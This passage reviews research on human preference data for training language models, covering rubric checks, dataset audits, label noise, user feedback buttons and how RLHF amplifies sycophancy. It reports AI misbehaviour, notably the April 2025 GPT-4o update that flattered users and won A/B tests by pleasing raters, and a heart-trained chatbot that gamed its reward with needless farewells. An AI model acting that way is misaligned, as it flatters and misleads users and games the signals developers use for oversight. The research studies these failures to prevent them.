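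*CDRRM* (2026) uses a check that takes less work, keeping a generated rubric only if a model using it picks the response that people preferred. But a model can pick the right response for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20–30% of correct choices had flawed explanations, even with leading models. They identified most of these flaws by comparing each explanation with the main points of the human comment.

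*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the comment than the name of a principle. It splits HelpSteer3 comments into separate reasons and leaves out generic remarks. For the bloodstain comment, one reason would be that hot water sets blood. The reward model earned a reward only if it chose the preferred response, and a larger one if its reasons matched the human ones. It scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, slightly above RLBFF's reasoning model, while training on the choice alone gave 84.9 and 75.7. The model recovered 25% of the human reasons before this training, 21% after training on the choice alone, and 37% after training on the reasons as well. On creative writing judged by other annotators, training on both raised the share only from 24% to 25%.

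Few preference datasets include comments, so *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 comments from HelpSteer3 to teach a model which points a good critique should cover. The model then wrote such points for 48,000 pairs that had only a preference label. A small reward model trained with this guidance averaged 69.2% on seven tests, compared with 65.9% when trained on the labels alone. Results improved with more human comments. A policy trained with a larger reward model of this kind scored 21.4 on Arena Hard v2, compared with 19.2 when the reward model was trained only on labels.

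However, criteria that predict preferences more accurately aren't necessarily better. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model that writes rubrics. Its rubrics became better at predicting preferences but less faithful. Reward models with higher preference accuracy also did not always produce better policies.

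## What the labels in public preference datasets reward

Developers train language models on hundreds of thousands of public preference labels, often from several datasets mixed together. These datasets usually don't record why people preferred one response over another. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) introduces a method for finding what the preferred responses have in common and applies it to seven datasets.

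A dataset's measurable preferences are the features that differ between its paired responses, such as tone or the use of lists. Its expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people chose.

### What a comparison can measure

People can only choose between the responses they see, so some information about their preferences is lost before any label exists. If both responses to the bloodstain question had recommended hot water, someone who preferred cold could not have shown it by choosing between them.

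In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared people's values with those expressed by language models. They surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Each person read 20 everyday requests and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposing values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all leaned towards secular values over traditional ones and towards self-expression over economic and physical security. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

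When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model with the usual randomness, the set contained a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Standard training methods still learned these preferences poorly from the PRISM dataset, even though its responses came from 21 models. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the two figures rose to 60% and 53%, and every training method they tried learned the preferences better. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

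Movva and colleagues found the same contrast in the response pairs themselves, which a developer can check before paying for any labels. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

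Asking for diverse values probably led some responses to raise subjects irrelevant to the request. In one Community Alignment example, a beginner wants help building a website, and one response starts with the environmental impact of websites. Mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues doubt that they were hostile to the subject. They think annotators rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when the request is about it.

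### From response pairs to named features

Movva and colleagues first use an embedding model to turn each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtract one response's vector from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time. It has 32 features for each dataset, and on average about four are active for any pair. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it, negative if B has more, and zero if the feature doesn't distinguish them.

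GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model uses this description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the labels correlate with the feature's values. In the 2026 version of the paper, they tested whether the autoencoder was necessary by replacing its features with individual numbers from the embedding or with principal components (the main directions of variation). An average of 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed this correlation check, compared with 12.7 for the individual numbers and 4.9 for the principal components.

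The last step relates each feature to people's choices with a logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Without the length term, a feature such as "uses headings and lists" would get credit for any preference for the longer responses it tends to appear in. The term also keeps length itself out of the results, so the audit doesn't measure how much people like long answers.

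Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. They compare pairs in which response A has more of the feature with pairs in which response B has more, holding the difference in length constant. Because they randomised the order of the responses, an effect of −31 points means that a response with the feature beats an equally long response without it roughly 35% of the time and loses roughly 65% of the time.

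These are correlations, so the feature may not be the reason for people's choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn a feature that predicts the label.

### What people chose in seven datasets

The table gives one feature that gained and one that lost in each dataset, with the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | A feature that gained | A feature that lost |
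|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Headings, lists and bold text: +19 | Refusing the request: −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' data from crowdworkers) | A neutral tone without profanity: +14 | Going along with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about contested topics) | An informative answer of several sentences: +44 | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics: −14 |
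| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions: +36 | Prose instead of a list: −48 |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Concise, direct advice: +31 | A brief reply without substance: −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | A detailed, reflective essay: +10 | Fulfilling a harmful request: −34 |
| Tulu 3 (a mixture used to train open models) | Fluent, coherent language: +43 | A very short response: −34 |

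Across datasets, people generally favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but some other preferences reversed from one dataset to the next. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters disliked refusals more than any other feature. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit, but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets.

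Developers who combine datasets may therefore be training on contradictory labels, like the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment. An average within one dataset could also mislead a developer. Lists won easily in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs. When they adjusted this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, they predicted the person's other choices slightly better.

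*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a separate audit, supports the finding about LMArena. It found that votes from this kind of website did little to encourage less harmful responses and, unlike other datasets, did not favour polite ones.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how much of people's choices the features capture by comparing predictions based on the features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a method gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random one that A lost. Averaged over the first five datasets in the table, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing would score 0.5.

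The average hides large differences between datasets. On LMArena, the features almost matched the reward model (0.700 against 0.716), so a short list of features accounts for most of what a reward model can learn there. On HH-RLHF, they scored 0.587 against 0.789, achieving only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A developer who read the list for HH-RLHF would therefore miss most of what a reward model learns from the labels. Preference data can also carry signals that no description of features would reveal.

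The method also tends to miss factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. Two versions of the bloodstain advice that differ only in whether they say "hot" or "cold" would probably have very similar embeddings, so the audit would hardly detect the difference.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% that mentioned at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore reflect some of the annotators' stated reasons, though the high rate for random features suggests that many of the matches are loose.

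### Relabelling the harmful choices

Many of the refusals that lost on LMArena were correct. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically refused a toxic request while the other complied, often with unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied.

The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs, then trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models. On the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%, a model trained on the original votes was right only 8.9% of the time, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. A model trained after 1,000 swaps was right 46.2% of the time, a gain of about 37 percentage points, which the paper reports as 37%. Scores on the other tests, including maths and instruction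 following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The effect is large for so few changes, since the LMArena data came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. But the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't use it to train a policy.

Relabelling also replaces voters' preferences with the developer's judgment. That is easy to defend when the winning response describes sexual abuse, but harder in one of the paper's examples, where the user asks for a comic interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who seems to have eaten the others. One model wrote it and the other refused. If relabelling covers requests like this, it trains the reward model to score refusals above black humour, and tests of maths and instruction-following might not reveal that.

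The votes also determine LMArena's public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Whether people notice a swapped choice

The audit takes each label as a true record of what someone preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if the record were wrong, using a method from earlier psychology experiments on "choice blindness". In those experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face they were handed.

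Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the response they had picked on a new page and asked them to justify it. In four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy.

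This doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were meaningless. Language models sorted the justifications by content, and Wu checked the results:

| Justification | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9% |
| Described the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to match either response | 35.5% |

About a third of the justifications still fit the original choice, so those people seem to have remembered something about it. Only about a fifth clearly supported the wrong response. The page also showed one response at a time. Many annotation websites keep both on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

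The experiment is better evidence that people are poor at checking their own records. If a software fault reversed some labels, annotators reviewing their choices one at a time would probably not report it. Wu describes a scoring bug that affected ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and went unnoticed for months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The experiment also weakens the case for relying on written comments, because a fluent reason for a choice may have little to do with why the person made it.

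AI judges have a different weakness. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred a response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When their first reply had contained only a letter indicating their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, and three other models also accepted significantly more. When Wu instead described the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91.4% of the time.

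Researchers can test whether someone has a stable preference by asking the same question more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no opinion on what they are rating and answer only because the task requires it. For example, an annotator might give the same routine greeting very different ratings. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Annotators can also be inconsistent when they find a question hard, and removing them may exclude people who see both sides.

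### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took all of HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) as training data and randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. The reward models started from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy barely changed at first, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank quickly. DeBERTa's gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at about 33%.

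The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose that a share p of people prefer response A, and someone swaps a share s of the labels. A then wins in a share

p′ = s + (1 − 2s)p

of the labels. If p is above one half, so is p′, as long as s is below one half. With enough data, the reward model therefore still ranks A first. But the best-fitting gap, log[p′ / (1 − p′)], gets smaller. The second column of the table applies this to a response that 90% of people prefer, and the other columns give Wu's results for DeBERTa.

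| Labels swapped | Best-fitting gap when 90% prefer A | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't change if the gap between the scores narrows but the order stays the same. It also doesn't show new errors that are offset by new correct rankings. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of pairs differently from the clean model. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

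A developer would find even the larger drops in accuracy hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues' researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time, so a reward model with accuracy in the low sixties could look normal for this dataset. Without a model trained on clean labels for comparison, the developer can't tell whether the low accuracy comes from bad labels or difficult pairs.

A smaller gap does real damage when errors in the scores become large compared with the gap that remains. If instead every score shrank by the same proportion, the ranking of responses would stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would then hold the policy closer to its starting point, but a developer could correct that by lowering β.

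To look for such damage, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best response to each prompt. The clean reward model then scored the picks. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. The advantage was smaller for models trained on more swapped labels, and disappeared when half the labels were swapped. The damaged models' own scores for their picks still rose as they chose from more candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who watches only the reward model's score will therefore see it rise even if the labels are bad.

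Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two separate tests, one using the pairs that were easiest for the reward model and the other using the hardest. Swapping labels on the hardest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the easiest left it largely intact. Real mistakes probably fall mostly on hard pairs, where people are least sure, so experiments with random swaps may understate the harm.

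*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, tolerated label noise better. It scored 0.757 on RewardBench when half of its training labels were arbitrary, compared with 0.843 on clean data. But with two possible labels, an arbitrary one is right half the time, so making half of them arbitrary leaves only a quarter wrong. This result is therefore closer to Wu's 20% and 30% conditions than to the 50% one. All these reward models depend on the direction of the label, unlike the weight edits of Uppaal and colleagues, which hardly changed when half the labels were swapped.

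### Why the scores came to follow length

As Wu swapped more labels, the scores became more closely tied to the length of the response. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, because all the scores were close to zero. But the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, reached its highest value there, 0.39. (The paper's main text compares 0.16 with 0.39, which are two different measures.)

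Wu describes this as growing reliance on surface features. This probably happens because the two responses differ in length in almost every pair, so a reward model can learn a slight preference for longer responses from the whole dataset, even when many labels are wrong. A quality such as not recommending hot water for bloodstains appears in only a few pairs, so a few wrong labels can keep the model from learning it.

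This can't explain the result at 50%, because with half the labels swapped, longer responses win as often as they lose. The preference for length must come from somewhere else, perhaps from how the original language model represents text, though Wu didn't test the cause.

Clean labels favour length too. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are consistently over-represented among chosen responses in preference datasets, and RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight imbalance. This preference is hard to correct because some of it is reasonable, as a longer answer may contain more useful information. The paper cites two existing methods, balancing the lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between length and score, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where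 annotators had good reason to want a longer answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by testing reward models on school maths questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. A language model rewrote correct answers to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. The aim was to stop length from making a wrong answer beat a right one, without making the reward model ignore length everywhere. Removing a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal activity closed the gaps in accuracy, and the model did as well as before on the original answers.

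### When a reward model disagrees with its own training labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model disagreed with many of the human labels in HH-RLHF, even though nobody had deliberately swapped them. The researchers compared the scores of two open-source reward models from the OpenAssistant project with the human choices in all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs. One model had trained on three other datasets, and the other had trained on those three and HH-RLHF.

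Training on HH-RLHF raised the model's overall rate of agreement with human choices from 57% to 74%. In the other 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". Both the trained model and the earlier one disagreed with the human choice in 18% of all pairs, and only the trained model did in the remaining 8%. The paper's abstract links the 26% to pairs where an AI labeller disagreed with people, but in the results section it is a share of the whole dataset.

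Some of the human labels are probably mistakes, so the 26% isn't purely the reward model's error rate. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It couldn't separate the two responses in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its choice matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked as people did, but for only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. Many of the disputed labels may therefore be wrong, although the reward models and GPT-4 Turbo could also share a bias that the annotators didn't have.

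Part of the disagreement comes from the reward model. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs, changing their tone while keeping the meaning as close as possible. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. It was more likely to switch to the rejected response when the rewording made that response sound more positive or the chosen one less positive.

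## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in deployed assistants

Companies that run chatbots can collect judgments from their users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response. This feedback costs almost nothing and concerns questions that people wanted answered. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on these ratings to its training. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

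### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the incident briefly on 29 April 2025 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. GPT-4o's training ended with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added the thumbs reward to this mixture, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data.

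The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

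Several tests had missed the problem. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users who weren't given it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions.

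The A/B test was a weak safeguard here because OpenAI judges models in these tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained this model on a reward derived from such ratings. The model could therefore do well on the test by pleasing people, even if its advice had become worse.

OpenAI is certain that the update increased sycophancy, but much less certain why. In its first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weight of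 the thumbs reward or describes a version trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, it had promised to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

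### A reward model trained on hearts

Meta has published the kind of figures that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the "love" reaction, a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a response. They argue that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users care about.

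About 0.1% of responses receive a heart. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million responses, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the reward model would train on enough of them. The model took the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation as input, and learned to predict the probability of a heart.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on users. A developer can therefore estimate, before releasing a model, whether users will give it more hearts.

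Next, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3, but the weight on the heart reward differed. Meta then tested them on its users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
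|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Hearts rose from about 10 in every 10,000 responses to 11 in one case and 13 in the other. The 95% interval for the smaller relative increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

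Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The model trained with the largest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with a farewell. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is the same kind of over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries, except that the text stayed fluent and users rewarded it.

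The other visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to penalise justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract that tendency.

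They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of responses with a heart on someone's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that they were still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using the chatbot.

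### What a thumb leaves out

If someone gives a thumbs-up to the bloodstain response that recommends hot water, the developer doesn't learn whether they would have preferred the corrected version. A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred. To measure the effect of losing that comparison, Han and colleagues took pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and kept one random response from each, labelled 1 if it had been chosen and 0 if it had been rejected. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. However, the people who supplied these labels had seen both responses, while a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one, so ratings from deployed assistants may lose more information.

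A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record the user's reason. The user may be reacting to the facts, the tone, an earlier response or their own good mood, and the reward model is trained without that information. An optional comment box would help only with the users who fill it in.

Most users don't click anything. Meta's dataset recorded a 0 for anyone who closed the window without clicking, whether they were satisfied or angry. The people who do click may differ from the rest, and they may change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who's in Charge?* that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to report them, so other kinds of conversation may make up a larger share of the ratings.

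Finally, people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, studied more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

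Some of the conversations contained signs of actual harm. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, ratings were still above average, and most of these users expressed no regret. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgment. In one group of cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". A rating can reflect regret that comes during the conversation, but not regret that comes a week later or harm the user never notices.

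In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. The user ratings apply to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious response.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, where agreement can do harm. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. User retention would therefore be a poor check on thumbs-up ratings, since flattery can raise both.

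### Training a policy on single labels

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, which thumbs ratings rarely provide. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only one response per prompt, labeled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

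Let r be the change in a response's log-probability since training began, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. Instead of comparing r with the value for a rejected response, KTO compares it with a reference point z, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is

λ₊ [ 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) ] for a good response

λ₋ [ 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) ] for a bad one

where λ₊ and λ₋ are weights. Suppose that λ₊ is 1, β is 0.1, and someone has given a response a thumbs-up. At the start, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training raises the response's log-probability by 20 and z stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.12. If z has also risen to 20, because the policy has moved just as far in general, the loss is still 0.5. The policy therefore has to favour this response more than it favours its usual output. Computing z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching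 prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. When there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ₊ to 10 to 15 times λ₋.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one test of school maths problems, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained with DPO on the same data. A model trained with KTO on only one response from each pair solved 50.0%. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses from the KTO data, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on what remained still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

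All these labels came from datasets of comparisons or ratings, with chosen responses counted as good and rejected ones as bad. The results show that training can work without paired responses, but they don't cover real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from a self-selected group of users.

KTO may cope better with wrong labels than DPO. DPO puts the most weight on pairs that it ranks incorrectly, but KTO's loss flattens like the APO losses, so an example has little influence once r is far from z. A thumbs-up on a response that has become very unlikely may be a mistake, and KTO largely ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. The protection develops only as training proceeds, because every r starts at 0, where all examples with the same weight λ are on the steepest part of the curve.

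When users disagree about a response, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the people who give feedback may not represent everyone who will use the model. This is a particular concern when so few users click.

### Noise that differs between responses

Some thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much more reliable than others. Most people will notice if a response ignores their question, but many would give a thumbs-up to clear instructions that contain a mistake. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two error rates for each response. The rate μ is the chance that the response is labeled bad if it is good, and ν is the chance that it is labeled good if it is bad.

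With these rates, a developer can replace each label, 1 or 0, with a corrected one:

corrected label = (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose that, for one kind of response, good responses get a thumbs-down 10% of the time (μ = 0.1) and bad ones get a thumbs-up 30% of the time (ν = 0.3). A thumbs-up then counts as 1.17 and a thumbs-down as −0.5. The corrected labels for a bad response average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, and those for a good response average 1. Although the individual labels fall outside the range from 0 to 1, the reward model's training loss is correct on average if the error rates are correct.

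Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine the error rates, so CleanRM also needs a small set of trusted labels, perhaps from experts. A small neural network estimates μ and ν for each response. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar responses. The method measures the remaining mismatch with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another.

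Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied between responses. The table gives R², where 1 means perfect prediction of the clean labels and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing their average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
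| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response accounted for much of the improvement. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with no correction.

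The noise in these tests was artificial, and real feedback could be much harder to correct. Suppose half of Meta's responses were good, only good ones received hearts, and 0.1% of all responses had hearts. Then 99.8% of the good responses would have the wrong label. The formula would count each heart as 500 hearts, so a few odd clicks could dominate the training.

The method also treats any departure from the trusted labels as an error, so a developer who uses it is choosing the experts' judgment over the users'. In one of the paper's examples, one response offers practical help and the other sympathy, and people who prefer sympathy count as noise. Experts could use the same mechanism to correct for flattery by marking flattering answers as bad even when users like them.

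### How far human feedback explains sycophancy

Human comparisons favor responses that agree with the user, but fairly weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade responses on a seven-step scale from strong disagreement with the user to explicit agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

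Agreeing with the user is often right, so the gap matters most when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they are probably more like the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down than paid annotators are.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this using the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices would score the agreeing response higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e²,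 or about 7.4. A model that agreed with a false belief 30% of the time before this training would then agree 76% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7%, so a model that already strongly favours the correct answer is partly protected. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

However, a reward model does not necessarily reproduce its users' bias. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They then selected among the responses with a preference model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were, although the thumbs data had suggested a stronger preference for them.

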